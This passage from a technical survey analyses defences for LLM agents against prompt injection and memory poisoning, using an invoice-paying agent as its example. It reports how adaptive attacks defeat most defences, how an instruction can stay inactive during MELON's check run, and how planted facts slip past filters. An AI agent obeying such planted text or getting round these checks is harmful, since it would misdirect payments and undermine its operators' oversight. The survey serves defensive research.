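Take 20 candidates, 3 drawn per run, and 11 runs. With one poisoned entry, p = 17/20 = 0.85, so each run has a 15% chance of drawing it. The attacker needs at least six such runs out of 11:

| Poisoned entries among 20 | Chance that a single run draws at least one | Chance that at least 6 of 11 runs do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 0.3% |
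| 2 | 28.4% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 40.4% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 50.9% | 52.4% |
| 5 | 60.1% | 75.5% |

Voting makes the more likely outcome of a single run even more likely. It therefore protects very well against one poisoned entry, but with four or more poisoned entries it does worse than a single run with three random entries. The certificate is useful only if something else limits how many entries an attacker can add. Sharma suggests quotas for each user and a filter for near-duplicates.

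Sharma's tests used five runs with five entries each. With one poisoned entry among 20 candidates, attacks succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials, below the certified limit of 10.4%, compared with 93–100% against tags alone. The vote reduced the success rate of the attack through ordinary queries from 65.3% to 5.3%. But with three poisoned entries in a pool of 13, 92.7% of attacks succeeded. Each question took ten model calls instead of one because every run needed an answer and a judgement.

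For comparison, Sharma tested a simplified version of A-MemGuard, which let 3.8% of attacks through but offers no certificate. That version compared an answer based on memory with one given without it, while the original method compares memories with one another, so the result is weak evidence of how well the original works.

The certificate also doesn't quite match the procedure, because its formula counts majorities while the procedure picks the most common of three labels. With 11 runs, five malicious answers would beat three correct ones and three labelled "neither". The host program should therefore accept an answer only if it has more than half of the votes.

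Voting can also exclude true facts that appear only once. If only one of the 20 notes contains Hallam's account number, that note also has a 15% chance of being in each run. It would reach a majority of runs about 0.3% of the time, so the agent usually wouldn't know the number. In Sharma's tests, accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 90% to 85%, but drawing five entries from a small store gave each entry a much better chance of being included.

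### Why honest answers rarely match

Replacing the judge with a host program that counts identical answers fails because honest runs word their answers differently, especially when they lack the information to answer. The malicious claim is specific and tends to recur in the same words. If two runs return the malicious answer and three return honest answers in different words, the malicious answer wins with two votes, since each honest answer gets only one.

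Sharma compared the two ways of counting on the same responses to 15 questions. The malicious answer won the vote on 14 questions when the host program counted identical text and on 2 when it counted the judge's labels. Over 450 trials, the malicious answer won 37.8% of the time with labels, so the small test exaggerated the benefit, but the difference remained large.

The judge can label an account number as malicious only if it has the correct one to compare against, and a company that can supply the correct number doesn't need a vote. For payments, ordinary code could extract the account number from each answer and count how many answers contain each number. This would ignore differences in wording without relying on a model to determine what is true.

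### Why copies of a model fail together

Voting works well in hardware because separate circuits mostly fail independently. Suppose each of three circuits gives a wrong result 5% of the time. If their faults are independent, the probability that at least two fail at once is

3 · 0.05² · 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Copies of one model share their weights and training, and usually their input as well. If three copies each fail on the same 5% of questions, the majority vote also fails on 5%, so the extra runs bring no benefit. A fraudulent invoice in the shared input can also give the copies a common reason to fail. If it misleads each copy 60% of the time, a majority vote among three raises the failure rate to about 65%, even if the copies' errors are otherwise independent.

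Sharma's certificate avoids part of this problem because its independence comes from the random draws and it assumes that every run with a poisoned entry goes wrong. But it covers only errors caused by poisoned entries. If the model misreads a genuine note the same way every time, all 11 runs may agree on the wrong number.

MELON's theoretical guarantee depends more heavily on independence. Zhu and colleagues propose running the agent with n different neutral requests and averaging the similarity scores. If the average score under attack is expected to be μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the probability of missing an attack is at most

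exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With 100 requests, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the formula gives about 0.03%. This figure holds only if the scores are independent, but all 100 come from the same model reading the same tool results. An instruction that takes effect only when the user asks for a payment would stay inactive in all 100 runs, so more runs wouldn't help.

Using models from different companies should make shared errors less common, although every model would still read the same invoice. The supplier register is a better check, because the fraudster's text can't change Hallam's account number there.

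## Trusted components, running costs and attackers who know the defence

Checking an account number against the supplier register protects Hallam's payment only if the register is correct and the host program makes the comparison. Every protection described so far relies on components like these, and an attacker who can't defeat the protection can attack the components instead.

### What the protections take for granted

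Nearly all of these defences rely on the host program, which checks the tags, compares proposed calls with the plan and decides what the model sees. An attacker who takes over this program can turn these checks off or sign forged memories with the company's keys. Signatures made elsewhere, for example on a finance manager's own device, are an exception.

The checks also depend on policies, including the labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that tracking a value's source is useless if the first label is wrong. Most designs label whatever the user types as trusted. If the manager pastes a paragraph from the fraudster's letter into a request, the host program treats it as the manager's own words.

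Most designs also assume that a tool does nothing beyond its description. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in the public registry for the agent OpenClaw. It also cites an audit of 42,447 add-ons, 26.1% of which had at least one vulnerability. A hostile payment tool could replace the account number after the host program's last check, and no earlier protection would detect the change.

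### What trusted hardware can prove

A company that runs its agent in a rented data centre also has to trust the operator, who could normally read the keys from memory or alter the host program. A trusted execution environment removes much of this risk by using the processor to isolate an area where even the machine's operating system can't read or change what runs.

Isolation alone doesn't tell the company which program is running. For that, the hardware offers remote attestation, a signed statement about the program it has loaded. The invoice company could use it to control who gets its keys:

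1. The company builds the host program from reviewed source code and records the program's hash.
2. It sends the machine a fresh random number. The hardware returns

 Sign_hw(H(program) ‖ random number ‖ public key)

 where the public key belongs to the program that is running.

3. The company's key service checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware, that the hash is the expected one, and that the random number is the one it sent.
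4. If everything matches, it encrypts the keys for memory tags and the payment ledger so that only that program can read them.

If an administrator at the data centre removes the approval step from the host program, the program's hash changes and the administrator receives no keys. *Towards Decentralized Trust and Governance for SSI-Compliant EUDI Wallets* (2026) describes a similar way of releasing keys for digital identity wallets. An attacker could still defeat this protection by opening the chip or tapping its internal connections.

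*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is good. A host program with a badly designed payment rule still produces the expected hash. The hash is therefore useful only if someone has audited the source and others can rebuild the same program from it. The software that checks the attestation is also part of the trusted base.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, an agent platform built on such hardware. Omega runs several agents inside one protected virtual machine and extends the protection to the graphics processor that runs the model. A trusted counter protects the agents' long-term memory against rollback. The attestation covers the platform, the model, the agent's code and its policy.

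On a benchmark of web tasks, each turn in Omega took on average 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, which isolate programs less strongly. These figures exclude attestation, which took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega can reuse most of those results, so attestation adds little to the running time of a long-running agent. However, the prototype lacked the hardware privilege levels meant to separate agents from the platform. The researchers estimated from a separate measurement that these would add at most 0.03%.

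Similar overheads have been reported for other systems. In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) put the agent, the model and third-party applications into separate protected machines on a small device, with an overhead below 5.15%. They used a prototype because no commercial hardware yet supported the design. In *EnclaveX* (2026), attesting the main processor, the graphics processor and the application took about 1.18 seconds.

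Bodea and colleagues also used a protocol checker to prove that if a user accepts Omega's attestation report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof assumes sound hardware, and Omega doesn't defend against physical attacks, side channels (leaks through effects such as timing) or components compromised after the check. The bank and the mail server usually lie outside the protected area too. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) makes the same point about external tools in general.

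### Attackers who adapt

Researchers usually test a defence against a fixed set of attacks F and report the average success rate. A real attacker can look for an attack outside F and use whichever works best. If s(x) is the success rate of attack x, then

- the test measures the average of s(x) over all x in F
- the attacker aims for the maximum of s(x) over every attack they can find

The two numbers can be far apart, especially if the developers had F in mind when they designed the defence.

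In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured this difference for 12 defences that rely on prompts, training, filters or a secret test. They used plenty of computing power to repeatedly generate attacks, score them and improve the best ones. Some attackers saw only the model's output, while others also saw a filter's confidence score or the model's internals.

Most of the defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Marking untrusted text with special delimiters had held attack success to as little as 1% on AgentDojo's fixed set, but the adaptive attack succeeded over 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter, did somewhat better, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time. More than 500 people took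 part in an attack competition. On a selected subset of scenarios, they collectively succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's request, was among the defences that failed. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time even when the search for them used no information about MELON. The rate rose to 95% when an attacker who knew the design made the hostile instruction inactive during the second run.

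These results don't apply directly to defences outside the model, where ordinary code decides whether a tool call may run. Narisetty and colleagues reviewed several of these, including CaMeL and FIDES, but attacked only Progent, which checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules. Code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them from the user's request and can extend them after reading tool results. The attacker in the study knew this and presented the harmful action as a routine, authorised step, hoping the model would extend the rules to allow it.

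Averaged over three runs with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. One of the three test environments had no successful attacks even without a defence. Without that environment, the three rates would be about 39%, 6% and 4%.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers wrote one attack template by hand and didn't optimise it. They suspect that the gentler wording aimed at the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the low figure partly reflects a weak attack.

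A broader test gives similar results for Progent. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each attack over six rounds, using only the success rates of earlier versions as feedback. The attacker didn't know which of ten defences was in use. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, and from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, the planner that allows supervised changes. Rewriting didn't help against Progent, which let 7.7% of attacks succeed, compared with 52.4% for an unprotected agent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall.

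A low success rate for fixed attacks can also be due to the model rather than the defence. In the *AutoDojo* tests, the standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to it would have looked excellent.

Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, on coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A test that tries each attack once measures only the first rate, but a fraudster can keep trying by sending a new invoice every week.

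### Winning without breaking a rule

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) presents CoDA, a design that enforces a policy while the model generates its output. Rewording an attack doesn't change what a fixed policy permits, so if the policy is sound, even an attacker who knows it can only steer the agent among the permitted actions. The defence was weaker when a model chose the policy, and adaptive attacks then succeeded in around 10% of banking scenarios.

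Steering among permitted actions can be enough, however. Let P be the set of actions the policy permits and H the set of harmful ones. A perfect enforcement mechanism guarantees that every action a satisfies

a ∈ P

The attacker then needs an action in P ∩ H. The guarantee prevents harm only if that intersection is empty, and no proof about the enforcement mechanism can establish that it is.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack in 90 cases with five models. Each attack left the user's task in place and corrupted one decision within it. In one case, an agent had to refund a buyer the $899.99 authorised by the shop's order record, but the buyer's evidence claimed $1,074.99. The agent needed the refund tool either way, so a rule about which tools it may use couldn't block the wrong refund without also blocking the right one.

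Progent barely reduced the attack success rate here, from 17.0% to 15.4%. In a closer analysis of two models, it blocked only eight of the agents' 116 harmful calls. Its good results in the other tests therefore mainly show that it resists attacks that require an unusual action.

DRIFT's filter, which removes suspicious instructions from tool results, did better but had a similar weakness. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time when the planted text stated a goal, such as issuing the larger refund, and 12.1% of the time when it misstated a fact, such as what refund the shop had authorised. A misstated fact looks like ordinary data, so it is harder for the filter to detect.

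### Protecting the agent's conclusions

Qu and colleagues ask what would have to hold for an agent's actions to reflect its user's intent. They name four properties. Instruction integrity means that every action follows from an authenticated user's instruction. Data flow integrity means that values reach only the places they may go. Judgement integrity means that irrelevant text can't sway the agent's conclusions, and tool integrity means that tools do nothing beyond their documented behaviour. They rated 11 defences, including these:

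| Defence | Instructions | Data flow | Judgement | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor (a model that removes injected text) | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| Progent | Partial | Guaranteed only where its rules apply | None | None |
| DRIFT | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| CaMeL | Full | Full | None | None |
| NemoClaw (isolates OpenClaw from the rest of the machine) | None | None | None | Partial |
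| IronClaw (isolation, permissions and filters for OpenClaw) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

No defence fully protects judgement. CaMeL is the strongest on the first two properties but doesn't protect judgement at all, because controlling tool calls has no effect on a conclusion the agent reaches without an improper call.

Suppose the company ordered paper from Marlow, a registered supplier, but never received it. Marlow sends an invoice anyway, with a paragraph about its long relationship with the company and an auditor's praise for its billing. The agent has to judge whether the invoice is genuine, and the paragraph leads it to assure the manager that everything is in order. The manager approves, and the company pays for paper it never received, even though the amount matches the purchase order, the account number comes from the register, the calls follow the graph, and every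 signature is valid.

Qu and colleagues define judgement integrity by comparing two versions of the evidence. If q is the user's question, d the data the agent has to read and δ added text that doesn't change the correct answer, the agent's conclusion J must satisfy

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

The auditor's praise is such a δ, because it has no bearing on whether the paper arrived. But the host program can't hide the invoice from the model, as it could when planning tool calls, because the invoice is part of the evidence.

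The definition also leaves out false evidence that is relevant to the question. If Marlow invents a delivery date, even a careful reader might believe it. Zhang and colleagues' approach is more useful here because it is based on which source has the authority to settle each decision. Marlow has that authority for its own invoice number, but only the warehouse can settle whether the paper arrived. If the company treats the warehouse's delivery record as final, ordinary code can compare the quantities without relying on the model's judgment.

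Some judgements, such as whether a consultant's report was worth its fee, have no such record. In those cases the manager should read the invoice and the report directly, because the consultant's flattery may already have influenced the agent's assessment.

Qu and colleagues argue that their four properties are sufficient together because every step an agent takes is reasoning, preparing an action or executing it. This seems to assume that the agent's stored state can be trusted. An agent restored to a checkpoint from before a payment could pay Hallam again, even with a genuine instruction from the user, the right account number and a trustworthy tool.

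### Four kinds of cost

Computing time is the smallest burden for most of these mechanisms, since checking a tag or a short ledger is much faster than calling a model. Trusted hardware slows every turn, but the delay hardly matters for an invoice that waits two days for approval.

Defences that make extra model calls cost more to run. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent made about 15 times as many calls per task because a model kept writing and revising the rules. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens, according to its developers. A developer's hand-written graph needs no extra calls.

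Lost work can be a far bigger drawback. In Zhang and colleagues' test, agents without a defence completed 95.3% of tasks when there was no attack. With CaMeL they completed 13.3%, although only 1.3% of attacks succeeded. The tasks required amounts and recipients from text that CaMeL's policy didn't trust. CaMeL's developers had reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Progent's loss also varied, from at most 7 percentage points in the *AutoDojo* tests to about 20 in Zhang and colleagues'. *AgentDyn* (2026) likewise found that nearly all defences with near-perfect results on older benchmarks struggled with open-ended tasks. A company therefore has to measure the loss on its own tasks.

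Fourth, the defences require human work. To test CaMeL, Zhang and colleagues had to write policies for the actions and set trust labels for the fields of each tool result. Qu and colleagues consider this impractical for large collections of third-party tools, but the invoice agent uses only a handful. Its company would write the rules once and revise them occasionally, whereas the manager has to approve every payment. Narisetty and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause approval fatigue and give attackers an opportunity to deceive the approver.

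The table summarises the mechanisms. Its figures are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack in Zhang and colleagues' test, which used the same conditions for each defence.

| Mechanism | Attacker it stops | Main gap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's seal on reasoning | Someone who edits or transplants stored reasoning | Forged reasoning in a document | Errors when the host program shortens or branches the history |
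| Fixed plan of calls | An outsider whose text asks for an extra action | Wrong values in permitted calls | Open-ended tasks fail |
| Fixed plan with value tracking (CaMeL) | An outsider who also supplies a sensitive value | Wrong conclusions, faulty policies | Lost work (13.3%) and policy writing |
| Rules for each call (Progent) | An outsider whose text asks for a forbidden action | Wrong values that the rules permit | Lost work (74.9%) and many model calls |
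| Removal of suspicious text (DRIFT's filter) | An outsider who gives open instructions | False claims that read like data | Extra model calls (98.0%) |
| Signed memory | Someone who writes to storage without a key | False notes from a deceived agent | Key management |
| Lineage | An outsider whose text the agent summarises | Influence that the host program missed | Blocked actions and user confirmations |
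| Execution ledger | A plugin that reports checks nobody ran | Claims that no recorded action can prove | Code for each decision it controls |
| Checkpoint counter, outside ledger and idempotency keys | Someone who restores old state or provokes a repeat | Services that don't honour the keys | Extra records and manual recovery |
| Cache checksum | Someone who flips bits in a shared cache | Damage before the first hash | Computing time on typical servers |
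| Vote over random memories | Someone who adds one or two false entries | Mistakes that all the runs share | Several times as many model calls |
| Trusted hardware | A data-centre operator who reads keys or alters code | Flaws in genuine code, physical attacks | Special hardware and slower turns |

Adding a second mechanism doesn't always stop the attacks that the first one misses. When Zhang and colleagues combined DRIFT's filter with its plan and argument checks, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone, and task completion fell from 98.0% to 88.9%. Both layers missed false values in calls that the task required.
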